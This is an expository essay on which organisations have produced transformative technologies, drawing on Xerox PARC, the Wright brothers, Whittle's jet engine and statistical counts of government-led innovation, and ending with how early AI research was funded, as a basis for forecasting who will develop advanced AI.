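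Xerox did well from the laser printer, which was close to its existing business of making and selling copiers. A laser printer is much like a copier that takes its image from a computer instead of a sheet of paper. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) notes that such inventions let Xerox recover its investment in PARC, at least for a time.

The personal computer did not fit so well. Xerox did not put a version on sale until 1981, and it cost more than $16,000. Steve Jobs of Apple had visited PARC in 1979, and Apple used many of PARC's ideas in the Lisa and Macintosh. Charles Simonyi, who had developed PARC's word processor, went to Microsoft and oversaw its office software. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, left to found a company that sold it.

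In 1959 two researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, invented the type of transistor that nearly all chips now use. Early versions were slow and unreliable, which made them unattractive for telephone equipment, and other companies did most of the work of turning the invention into products. AT&T, like Xerox, missed large profits, but in both cases the public lost much less because other firms could use the ideas.

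### Why large companies withdrew from science

From about 1980, large American companies did less and less scientific research. Arora and colleagues report that research fell from about 30 percent of business spending on research and development in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015, while development's share rose. Outside the life sciences, the average number of scientific papers per company roughly halved between the 1980s and the 2000s, but patents rose from about 10 a year to more than 70. General Electric's central laboratory had 1,649 staff with doctorates in 1979 and 475 in 1998, although the company's sales had quadrupled. AT&T was broken up in 1984 after a second antitrust suit and gave up most of Bell Laboratories in 1996. DuPont closed its central research laboratory in 2016.

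Kressel mainly blames Japanese competition, which reduced profits in the 1970s and made managers cut projects that would not pay off soon. Arora and colleagues add that products went out of date faster, investors became more demanding, and managers feared paying for another PARC. It also became easier for companies to get inventions from elsewhere. In 1980 Congress let universities own and license patents from federally funded research, and patents granted to universities rose from 380 that year to 3,088 in 2009. Investors funded start-ups that turned university discoveries into products, and large companies could buy the results.

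Arora and colleagues think that universities and start-ups have only partly replaced the old laboratories. University scientists tend to choose problems that interest other scientists, and their results often need a lot of work before anyone can use them. Start-ups can do some of that work, but few can afford to keep physicists, chemists and engineers together on one problem for years. The early history of the laser supports this view. A Columbia University physicist and a Bell researcher published the main theory in 1958, but universities were slow to follow it up. Companies had the equipment and the experience with materials, and in 1963 industrial scientists wrote 71 percent of American papers on lasers.

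It is harder to show that the decline of corporate laboratories slowed the economy. Arora and colleagues report that American output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. But the slowdown began before most of the laboratories shrank, so their decline cannot have started it. Counts of papers may also exaggerate the decline in corporate research, because some companies kept doing research but published less of it. From 1989, for example, IBM encouraged its researchers to patent their results instead of publishing them. But General Electric also lost more than 1,100 scientists and engineers with doctorates, which a change in publishing habits cannot explain.

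Some companies, including drug firms such as Pfizer and Amgen, instead published more research. Arora and colleagues argue that companies continue to do research when they can use the results themselves and keep them from competitors. In 2015, Google and Microsoft wrote nearly 90 percent of the scientific papers from six of the largest American technology companies, and Google's research soon became central to AI.

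## Independent inventors and small companies: the aeroplane and the jet engine

Wilbur and Orville Wright built the first successful aeroplane with only the income from their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, whereas AT&T and Xerox could pay for years of research out of the profits from telephones and copiers. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had War Department money to build an aeroplane but failed twice in the last three months of 1903. About thirty years later Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, started a private company to build a jet engine after the British government had turned him down. The government later became the company's main customer and then its owner.

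### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

Langley began well ahead. In May 1896 he launched an unmanned steam-powered model from a houseboat on the Potomac River, and it flew about 3,300 feet. Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* calls this the first successful flight of a sizeable engine-driven heavier-than-air machine. In 1898 the War Department agreed to pay for a version that could carry a man, and gave him $50,000 in two instalments. Counting the Smithsonian's own funds, he spent about $73,000, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*.

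The Wrights spent less than $1,000 in cash, including their train fares. Orville gave this figure to Fred Kelly, who reports it in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. Kelly thought the total would still have been under $2,000 if the brothers had charged for their own labour. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) repeats an estimate that Langley spent 70 times as much as the Wrights.

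Langley put most of his effort into power. His assistant Charles Manly and the engine builder Stephen Balzer took almost five years to produce a superb engine, which gave 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds. The aircraft around it was mostly a scaled-up copy of Langley's models. If a designer makes every part of a machine four times as long, the wings have 16 times the area but the materials weigh 64 times as much. The full-sized frame had to be so light that it was very weak. The aircraft was also hard to steer, because the tail moved only up and down and the rudder was in the middle, where it had little effect. Manly, who was to fly it, would have been little more than a passenger, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*.

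The Wrights started from the opposite view. Wilbur argued in 1901 that other people already knew roughly how to make wings that lifted and engines light enough to carry, but nobody could balance and steer a machine in the air. Once that problem was solved, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance" (Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*). The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, and had flown for only about five hours in five years before a crash killed him. The Wrights used cables to twist the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. They tested this on kites and gliders over the sand at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where a bad landing usually required only some repairs.

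Their 1901 glider steered fairly well but produced only a third of the lift they had expected. Engineers of the time calculated lift like this:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and Lilienthal had published tables of its values. The number k converts speed into air pressure, and most people used a value of 0.005, which dated from the eighteenth century. The Wrights could not tell which number was wrong, so they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan driven by the engine that ran their shop tools. They hammered strips of sheet steel into small wings and made two balances to measure the forces on them. NPS History records that they tested more than 200 shapes in about two months.

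The Wright brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The larger error was in k, the air-pressure coefficient in the lift equation. It should have been about 0.0033, so the usual value overstated lift by half. Their wind gauge had also been reading too high. NASA credits them with having the most detailed wing data in the world by the end of 1901.

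They designed a new glider from this data and made nearly 1,000 flights in it in the autumn of 1902. They then needed an engine. Car makers were too busy to supply one, so their mechanic Charles Taylor helped them build their own. It was running on the test block six weeks after they began designing it. It produced only 12 horsepower, but that was enough with efficient wings and propellers.

Langley's machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. On 17 December the Wrights made four flights at Kitty Hawk, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

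Manly blamed the catapult for both of Langley's failures, and the Army's observer agreed that the machine had never had a fair test. Engineers who later studied the machine concluded that its wings were too weak for flight. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft maker whom the Wrights were suing, got it into the air for short hops, but only after altering it considerably. Another $50,000 would probably not have helped Langley unless he had spent it on a different design.

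Other private inventors failed as well, so this was not simply a contest between private enterprise and the state. Wright and Wright mention that Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and that a machine paid for by the French government did no better. The brothers also began by reading Langley's published research and pamphlets from the Smithsonian. They differed from the others mainly in their method. Their independence did help in one way, by letting them fail in private. After newspapers and members of Congress mocked Langley, the War Department refused to give him any more money.

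### Whittle and Power Jets

Propellers work badly at very high speeds, and piston engines lose power in thin air. In 1929 Whittle, then a 22-year-old pilot, thought of an engine that would avoid both problems. In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air and a burner heats it. The hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward.

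Whittle took the idea to the Air Ministry, which ran the air force. Its specialist, Alan Griffith, who was working on a turbine to drive a propeller, found mistakes in Whittle's calculations. The ministry declined to support the project, largely because no available metal seemed able to stand the heat and stress. Whittle patented the idea anyway, but he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not spare the £5 renewal fee and the ministry would not pay it.

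That year two former air force officers, Rolf Dudley-Williams and James Collingwood Tinling, offered to find Whittle investors. In January 1936 they founded Power Jets with an investment bank, O. T. Falk and Partners. The bank put in £2,000, with an option to invest £18,000 more, and took 51 percent of the shares. Whittle and his two partners held the rest. Whittle was still a serving officer, and the air force allowed him to spend six hours a week on the company.

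Power Jets had no factory, so it paid British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, to build the first engine. The engine ran in April 1937 and immediately raced out of control. Whittle spent the next two years rebuilding and testing it, often short of money. The ministry's first contract, for £5,000, brought in no money until March 1938. The ministry ordered a flight engine and an aircraft to put it in only in June 1939, after its director of scientific research had watched a successful run. Gloster built the aircraft, which first flew on 15 May 1941.

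By then the government was paying for nearly all the work, and it did not intend to let Power Jets manufacture the engine. In 1940 it had given that job to Rover, a car maker, whose engineers began changing the design without Whittle's agreement. The two companies quarrelled and progress was slow. Around the end of 1942 Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work in exchange for a tank-engine factory. Rover had run the engine for 37 hours in December 1942, and Rolls-Royce ran it for 390 hours the following month. In May 1943 the engine passed a 100-hour test at full power. Gloster's Meteor fighter, powered by two of these engines, entered service in July 1944.

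In October 1941 the government also sent a Power Jets engine and the plans for a better one to the United States, where General Electric had its own version running by the following April.

In 1943 Whittle suggested to Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, that the state should nationalise the whole jet industry. He thought it unfair that other companies were getting the production orders after private investors had taken the early risk. Cripps decided to nationalise only Power Jets. He wanted a national research centre, and the government had already put far more into the company than its shareholders had.

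The ministry first offered £100,000 and then £135,500. The directors thought this was too little, but the ministry refused to let an arbitrator set the price, and the directors accepted in March 1944. Dudley-Williams and Tinling received almost £46,800 each, and those who had invested cash or services got back about three times their investment. Whittle had already offered to give up his shares, and the ministry sent him £10,000. A royal commission later awarded him £100,000.

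The state-owned company kept its staff at first, with Whittle as chief technical adviser, and took in the government's own turbine researchers. But private engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor, and the government soon decided that the company should do research and leave industry to design and make engines. Whittle resigned in January 1946. Sixteen of his engineers followed when the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment that year.

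Power Jets is one of the few precedents for nationalising a company at the forefront of a new technology, as some writers now propose doing with AI companies. But the government already had most of the control it needed before it bought the shares. As the only customer, it could choose who made the engines and hand the designs to other firms. Ownership gave it a research laboratory, but many of the people who had made the laboratory valuable then left. This probably did little damage to the British jet engine industry, because Rolls-Royce and de Havilland were already developing successful engines of their own.

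### Von Ohain and Heinkel

Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, thought of a jet engine independently while finishing his doctorate at Göttingen. He paid a local garage mechanic, Max Hahn, to build a model. It did not run properly, but von Ohain's professor recommended him to Ernst Heinkel, who owned an aircraft company and was fascinated by speed. Heinkel hired von Ohain and Hahn in 1936.

Von Ohain had a test engine running in 1937, the same year as Whittle. It burned hydrogen, which ignites easily, so he could show that the principle worked before he had learned to burn liquid fuel steadily, the problem that was delaying Whittle. Heinkel gave him engineers, workshops and a purpose-built aircraft, the He 178, which made the world's first jet flight on 27 August 1939, more than twenty months before Whittle's engine flew.

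Heinkel paid for this work himself and told the German air ministry little about it. Meanwhile, the ministry's engineers were persuading established engine makers to start jet projects. Heinkel later built a jet fighter, but the ministry preferred Messerschmitt's, which used Junkers engines. Von Ohain had a much easier start than Whittle, but as in Britain, a larger engine maker got the production orders.

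### What gave small organisations a chance

The Wrights' greatest advantage was that their experiments were cheap. A steel model wing cost almost nothing, and they could use what they learned from each test in the next design. By contrast, nobody could test an atomic bomb until the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars making the fissile material. The jet engine fell between these two. Whittle could learn little without running a complete engine, so he needed outside money from the beginning, as Fairchild later did and AI start-ups do now.

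Expert disbelief also helped, because it kept richer competitors away. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in a magazine that a flying machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. Dayton's newspapers ignored the Wrights even when the brothers were flying over a field eight miles from the city. Experts doubted the jet engine too. In June 1940, ten months after the He 178 had secretly flown, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines would be too heavy for aircraft. But disbelief can also keep investors away, and Whittle lost about six years between having his idea and finding them. Experts are also right about most of the strange inventions they dismiss.

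Large firms may also neglect an idea that would make their existing products obsolete, as AT&T did when it resisted Baran's network. This may explain why Heinkel, an aircraft maker, backed von Ohain before any of the big engine companies started a jet project. Heinkel sold airframes, so a new kind of engine could only improve his products. The evidence from Britain is weaker. The firms that turned Whittle down mostly objected to the cost or to the lack of suitable metals, and Rolls-Royce hired Griffith to work on turbines in 1939, when it was selling piston engines as fast as it could make them. The explanation does not apply to the Wrights, because there was no aircraft industry to threaten.

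### Why production needed larger partners

None of these advantages lasts once a device works and someone has to make thousands of copies. A factory needs machine tools, suppliers and people who know how to make every part the same, and it needs money long before it earns any. Rolls-Royce could run jet engines for ten times as many hours as Rover because it already had test equipment and engineers who had spent years making aircraft engines reliable. The state was also the only buyer of fighter engines, and in wartime it decided who got metal and skilled workers.

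The Wrights moved into production more slowly because they had no customer. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles, but the same War Department board that had supported Langley turned them down. The Army gave them a contract in 1908 for an aircraft that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour. In 1909 a group of wealthy investors put $1 million into a new Wright Company, which bought the brothers' patent for $100,000 in cash, 40 percent of its stock and a 10 percent royalty. The company then put much of its effort into suing other aircraft makers. From 1909 to 1914 the US Army acquired only about 30 aeroplanes. Mass production began in Europe with the First World War, when British factories alone built about 55,000 aircraft to government order.

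### Research on small teams

The Wrights and Whittle are famous partly because they succeeded, so their stories don't show how often small groups produce radical inventions. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to measure this by analysing 65 million papers, patents and software projects from about half a century. They circulated the study in 2017 as *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* and published it in *Nature* in 2019.

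Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later works cite a paper or patent:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If eight later works cite only the new paper, two cite both, and ten cite only the references, the score is (8 − 2) / 20, or 0.3. A score near 1 means the paper has largely replaced what came before, and a negative score means people use it as an addition to earlier work. Wu, Wang and Evans found that larger teams received more citations but had lower disruption scores for papers, patents and software. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, add that small teams' disruptive work can take ten years or more to show up in citations.

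In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that the result comes mostly from the formula. Larger teams list more references, which makes it more likely that a later author will cite at least one of them. This raises both B and R and lowers the score. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until papers by teams of every size had similar numbers of them, the pattern reversed. They also designed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and takes the average. Across 47 million papers, the average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better at identifying papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

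Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They object that the new index makes almost every important paper look disruptive. A paper scores below zero against a reference only if more than half of the works citing the paper also cite that reference. Little-known references rarely have enough citations for this, so a long list of them pushes the average up. For example, a Nobel-winning paper that extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references, papers by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to be in the lowest 5 percent on the old index.

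The reply identifies a real fault in the new index, but it does not explain why the pattern reversed on the old index when Huang and Xie evened out the references. A larger share of papers at the bottom also does not prove a smaller share at the top, since large teams could produce more of both. It is therefore unclear whether small teams' scientific papers are more disruptive. Huang and Xie did not test patents or software, so their results do not directly challenge the original finding for those.

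Even if the finding holds, it is about the number of people named on a piece of work, which can be small in a very large organisation. The 1948 paper that announced the transistor had two authors, Bardeen and Brattain, who worked for one of the largest companies in the world.

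## What counts of many cases show

The history of a single technology cannot show how often each kind of organisation produces transformative technologies, so several researchers have looked for patterns across many. They usually list technologies, sort them by a fixed rule and count the results. Two of these counts are meant to help forecast who will control advanced AI. In such a forecast, the past cases that resemble the future one are the *reference class*, and the share of them with a given outcome is the *base rate*.

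### Inventors and company laboratories

In the 1950s many people believed that invention had moved from independent inventors to the research laboratories of large firms. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) tested this belief in *The Sources of Invention*, first published in 1958, against the histories of about 60 twentieth-century inventions that they thought gave a fair cross-section of the century's technical progress. A summary by Jewkes, which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted under the same title (FEE, 1958), lists 61 of them, including acrylic fibres, penicillin, radar, the jet engine, the transistor and the zip fastener.

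More than half of the cases counted as individual invention, but the category was broad. It included people who worked on their own behalf with little money, and people at universities and similar institutions who were free to choose their own work. Florey's team at Oxford, which had money from a government council and an American charity, could therefore count as individual inventors. The other inventions came from companies of every size, and a few cases "defied classification" because a government station, a company, university scientists and independent inventors all made important contributions. Jewkes's clearest conclusion was that no simple generalisation was possible.

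The study covered invention but not development. It therefore credited the jet engine to Whittle and von Ohain and did not count the later work of Rolls-Royce and the British government. It also left out atomic energy and space satellites, the two recent technologies that had depended most on the state. Because its list included the safety razor, the ball-point pen and the self-winding watch but not the atomic bomb, it was likely to favour inventors with small workshops.

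Patent records nevertheless suggest that the result Jewkes and his colleagues reached was reasonable for its time. In *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930*, Nicholas (2010) found that independent inventors still received over half of American patents by 1930, and more than three times as many as firms with research laboratories. According to *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*, individuals still had nearly half of all patents through the 1950s. Jewkes's result may therefore be about what one would expect if patents from independent inventors and companies were equally likely to become important.

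In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) argued that independent inventors survived because their work is uncertain. Nobody can plan a major invention in detail, so large laboratories have less of an advantage there than in routine development. Established firms also tend to overlook the profit in radical inventions, and Nelson gave radio and the jet engine as examples of technologies that needed new companies.

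### Award-winning American products

In *Where Do Innovations Come From?* (2008), Fred Block and Matthew Keller used prizes to study a later period. Every year since 1963, *R&D Magazine* has named the 100 best new products on the market. Organisations enter their own products, outside juries assess them, and the editors make the final choice. Block and Keller picked three years at random from each of four decades, between 1971 and 2006, and classified all 1,200 winners by the organisations that had developed them.

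In 1971 private companies developed 83 of the 97 American award winners without a public partner. In 2006 they developed only 27 of 88 that way. The other 61 came from government laboratories, universities and other public bodies, or from young companies that had grown out of such institutions with federal research money. Government laboratories won the most, about 35 awards a year, and most of those went to the Department of Energy's laboratories, which began as part of the nuclear weapons programme.

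Block and Keller also write that large firms acting on their own produced about 80 percent of the American winners in the 1970s, but the share is about 40 percent in their yearly figures. Companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, won 38, 40 and 29 awards alone in the three sampled years of that decade. The 80 percent seems to describe private firms of all sizes. The number of awards that large firms won alone still fell steeply, to two in 2006.

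This does not mean that large firms had stopped inventing. In the "Invention" chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) points out that General Motors and Ford spent more on research and development at the end of the twentieth century than any other private companies. Much spending of this kind goes on improving existing products, which is unlikely to win a prize. Block and Keller accept that the prize juries favour clever devices that appeal to engineers.

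Block and Keller's other main finding is that by the 2000s about two-thirds of American winners involved more than one organisation. The share is this high partly because they counted every award to a public laboratory as a collaboration, on the grounds that a company eventually has to sell the product. In 2006 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory developed two winning programs by itself, one for data mining and one for translating between computer languages, but both count as collaborations.

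They also found that the number of federally funded winners rose from 41 in 1975 to 77 in 2006, although their breakdown for 1975 adds up to only 37. They think the real increase was larger, because they used a stricter test for 2006. For 1975, they counted a private firm's product if the firm got at least 1 percent of its revenue from the government, even if the money went to a different division. For 2006, the money had to go to the unit that made the product.

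The awards probably understate the government's role because they leave out weapons, which received most federal research money. They also credit only the last step in a product's history, when companies are most likely to be involved. But they may overstate how much the role of public laboratories grew. From 1980 Congress pushed these laboratories to commercialise their work, which gave them a new reason to enter the competition. More entries would have brought them more awards even if their inventions were no better than before. Block and Keller argue that the juries had no reason to prefer public entrants, but fair juries would not correct for a change in who entered.

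### Ruttan's case for military demand

Ruttan studied fewer and much larger technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet, and satellites for communication and earth observation. In each case he argues that military research and purchasing brought the technology to commercial use. In the late 1940s, for example, Boeing's engineers doubted that sales of a jet airliner would cover its development cost. The company then won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker that could refuel bombers in flight, which solved the problem of paying for what became the Boeing 707. The Korean War led IBM to start making commercial computers.

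Ruttan claims in the abstract of the same lecture that each industry would have been "substantially delayed" without this support. That is easier to defend than a claim that the technologies would never have appeared. But he does not estimate how long the delays would have been, and some of his evidence is disputed. For example, he puts defence purchases at almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960, but by other figures the whole government's share that year was only 48 percent.

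Ruttan's six cases cannot provide a base rate, because he chose them to make his argument. He says he wants "to demonstrate" the importance of military support, and that he first noticed it while rereading his earlier book on technology and growth. He then wrote about technologies for which military support was important. His lecture also contains counterexamples. Private companies did all the early development of electric power, and foundations and civilian agencies paid for most of the research behind biotechnology.

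Ruttan did not expect the pattern to continue. By his account, defence purchases had fallen to less than half their 1985 peak by the turn of the century, and the armed forces had become more interested in short-term needs. He did not think private firms would fill the gap without substantial public support, since few can wait ten or twenty years for a return.

### Two counts made for AI

In 2024 a researcher on the EA Forum, a discussion site, asked how often the US government had controlled important innovations. Most of the cases and labels came from Bill Anderson-Samways, who later co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study. The list has 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, which are general-purpose technologies, dual-use technologies, or ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. The government counts as the controller if it could make at least half of the important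 decisions. Where several bodies shared control, the researcher divided the case between them, so the totals are not whole numbers.

| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.3 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Other projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10–46% |

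The intervals come from a standard formula, explained below, not from the 2024 study. "War or cold war" covers the two world wars and the Cold War. A project counts as costly if it took a share of the economy that would be worth at least a billion dollars today. The researcher found no clear decline in government control over time, but the chart for this used groups of only three innovations.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* uses a longer list, of 35 American innovations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted these into five classes and asked whether each innovation met their strict definition of a government-led project. They took the cases from lists other people had made, so they could not choose individual technologies to suit a conclusion.

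| Class | What qualified | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | On Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list | 40% |
| Ambitious science projects | A serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years it ran | 78% |
| Past AI systems | Historically significant, with more than 1,000 citations | 23% |

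Most of the government-led projects were either contracts with a private company or consortia in which the government coordinated several laboratories. The armed forces or intelligence agencies controlled 77 percent of the government-led projects, on a simple average across the classes.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also built a tool that combines the five classes. It uses linear regression to estimate how much belonging to each class changes the chance that a project is government-led, then applies all five effects to advanced AI. With equal weight on every class, the tool estimates a 59 percent chance that advanced AI will be government-led, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent. A plain average of the five classes' percentages would be 52 percent. The regression has to extrapolate because probably no past technology belonged to all five classes.

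### Why the two counts differ

The new classes explain only part of the difference. Megaprojects raise the 2025 study's figures and past AI systems lower them, but the three classes that both studies use have figures of 40, 63 and 57 percent in the 2025 study, all well above the 2024 study's 28 percent. The definitions probably do not explain the difference either, because the 2025 study requires the government to acquire the result, which should make its figures lower.

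The main reason is probably that the 2024 list includes innovations from other countries, which the US government had little chance of controlling. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed everything that was not developed solely in the United States, including the car, antibiotics, the structure of DNA and the Human Genome Project. Removing ten cases with no American government control from the 2024 list would raise its base rate from 28 percent (7.7 of 27.5) to 44 percent (7.7 of 17.5).

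The 2024 figure therefore estimates the chance that the US government controls an important innovation made anywhere in the world, while the 2025 figures estimate that chance only for American innovations. The figures can easily be consistent. If 60 percent of important innovations were American and the government controlled 47 percent of those, it would control about 28 percent of the world total.

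The second study does not independently confirm the first. Anderson-Samways supplied almost all the labels for the 2024 count and co-wrote the 2025 one, so the same mistakes could appear in both.

### How much a few cases matter

With so few cases, chance could have a large effect on these percentages. Suppose the cases are a random sample from a much larger set of innovations. If the government controlled a share p of the n cases in the sample, a common formula for the 95 percent interval around the true share, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

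[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The government controlled three of the eight costly projects, so p is 0.375 and n is 8. The formula gives 0.416 ± 0.279, or roughly 14 to 69 percent. The data are consistent with the government controlling anywhere from about one in seven costly projects to about two in three. The interval for the other projects lies mostly inside this one, so the count is very weak evidence that cost makes a difference.

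The comparison between war and peace is not much stronger. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17. If war had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Better evidence for an effect is that governments started the Manhattan Project and the Radiation Laboratory explicitly in response to war. The 2024 researcher makes a similar argument, but admits that the comparison is largely between the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War and all other years. Anything else that changed between those periods could also have caused the gap.

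Reclassifying a few innovations could change the results as much as chance could. If three more of the 27.5 innovations counted as government-controlled, the base rate would rise from 28 to 39 percent. The results also depend on where the line for costly projects is set. ARPANET cost the equivalent of about $675 million today, which puts it below the billion-dollar line. If the line were half a billion dollars and ARPANET counted as fully government-controlled, the government-controlled share would rise to four of nine, or 44 percent, among costly projects and fall to 20 percent among the others.

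The classes in the 2025 study may be just as small. Its 78 percent could be seven cases out of nine, which would give a confidence interval of 45 to 94 percent, and its 57 percent could be four out of seven.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they account only for chance in a random sample. These technologies are not a random sample, and the formula assumes every label is correct.

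### Disputes over the labels

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the 2024 count treats the aeroplane as entirely free of government control, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all building aircraft for the US government during the Second World War. The researcher replied that the label refers to the inventors, the Wright brothers, who had no connection with the government. The commenter answered that the same rule would classify AI by the people who invented neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s.

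Ruttan counts aircraft among the technologies that depended on military demand, while the 2024 study counts the aeroplane as private. Both labels are defensible because they describe different stages. The Wrights built the first working aeroplane with their own money, and governments paid for most of the early large-scale production.

The main problem with the 2024 list is that it uses different stages for different technologies. The researcher acknowledges this, and argues that a mixture is acceptable because nobody knows whether the crucial step towards advanced AI will be a scientific breakthrough, a large increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. That is reasonable for a rough starting point, but the 28 percent still depends on which stage the list happens to use for each technology. The researcher also suggests a better method, which is to code every stage separately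 and give more weight to those likely to matter most for AI.

The human genome is a clearer mistake. The commenter pointed out that the study gave the US government no control over decoding it, although the government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. Zero is too low a score, though full control would be too high because other countries and a private company also took part. This is one of only 12 peacetime cases, so giving the government full control would raise the peacetime share from 19 to 28 percent and cut the gap between war and peace by more than half.

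The commenter also thought the list looked arbitrary. It includes nanotechnology, a whole field, alongside a single technique for extending the range of animals a virus can infect. It has the Standard Model of particle physics but not quantum mechanics or relativity, and it leaves out CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter. The researcher agreed this was a concern, blamed a lack of time for most omissions, and described the results as exploratory guesses. The 2025 study borrows existing lists, which protects it from cherry-picking but also carries over any odd choices the original compilers made.

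### Overlapping classes and American cases

A technology can belong to several of the five classes in the 2025 study. Before Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed the foreign cases, the steam engine was on the lists of general-purpose technologies and ambitious science projects, and nanotechnology was on those of general-purpose and dual-use technologies. An expensive weapon could easily count as an ambitious science project, a dual-use technology and a megaproject, so high percentages in these three classes may partly reflect the same few projects. The regression handles this overlap better because it is designed to separate the effects of the classes. But it cannot do so precisely with only 35 innovations, which helps explain why its interval runs from 21 to 88 percent.

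Some classes also favour one kind of organisation by design. Few private bodies could spend 0.1 percent of American GDP on one project, so the government unsurprisingly led most of the megaprojects. The rule for past AI systems is biased against government projects, because a secret military system cannot collect 1,000 citations. The 23 percent therefore covers published AI research and may understate the government's role. Anderson-Samways and Delaney partly address these biases by letting users of their tool choose how much weight to give each class.

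They restricted the list to American innovations because they wanted to forecast what the US government would do. This was sensible, since Britain's Post Office or Germany's wartime ministries may be a poor guide to Washington, but it also removed useful evidence. None of their cases was a nationalisation, and one workshop participant gave this as a reason to think that nationalising an AI company was unlikely. Britain's purchase of Power Jets in 1944 was a nationalisation, but the restriction excludes it. A list of American successes can show that a method is rare in the United States, but not how it would work.

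### The missing failures

All five datasets leave out failures. Edgerton complains that historians have written histories of some of the technologies that later succeeded, not a history of invention. Governments funded Langley's aeroplane, the German uranium project and the US Army's scheme for stacking tiny electronic components, but none of them would appear in a list of important innovations. The many private inventors who failed to fly before the Wrights would be missing too.

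If a count leaves out failures, it is impossible to tell from it which kind of organisation is better at developing technology. Suppose governments start 10 projects and 5 succeed, while companies start 100 and 10 succeed. A list of successes would show 10 private projects and 5 public ones, so companies would look twice as good, even though the government projects had five times the success rate.

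The omission is less serious for a forecast. Someone who assumes that advanced AI will be built and wants to know who will build it needs the government's share of successes, which these lists provide. But that share depends on how many projects each side starts. If governments in the example above started only one project and companies still started 100, the expected successes would be 0.5 for governments and 10 for companies. The government's share would fall from 33 percent to about 5 percent, even though neither side's success rate had changed.

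## Which organisations have produced AI so far

Only 23 percent of the past AI systems in the 2025 forecasting study were government-led, but governments paid for much of the research behind the rest. Military money supported most American AI laboratories for decades. In the 1980s, Japan and the United States each tried to build intelligent machines through a large state programme, and companies took the lead only after 2012.

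### The perceptron and ARPA's laboratories

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The US Navy's research office paid for it. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes its three layers. Light-sensitive cells registered a pattern and sent signals through random wiring to 512 association units. Each unit whose inputs added up to more than a set threshold sent a signal to one or more of eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Training changed the strength of each association unit's signal according to how it had contributed to earlier answers. Small electric motors set these strengths, so wiping the machine's memory took about 20 minutes. Today's neural networks also learn by adjusting the strengths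 of connections, but they have many more layers and billions of connections.

Other approaches to AI began mostly in private organisations, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950 and later brought two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work with him. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and IBM sent researchers. But IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 advised against broad support for AI.

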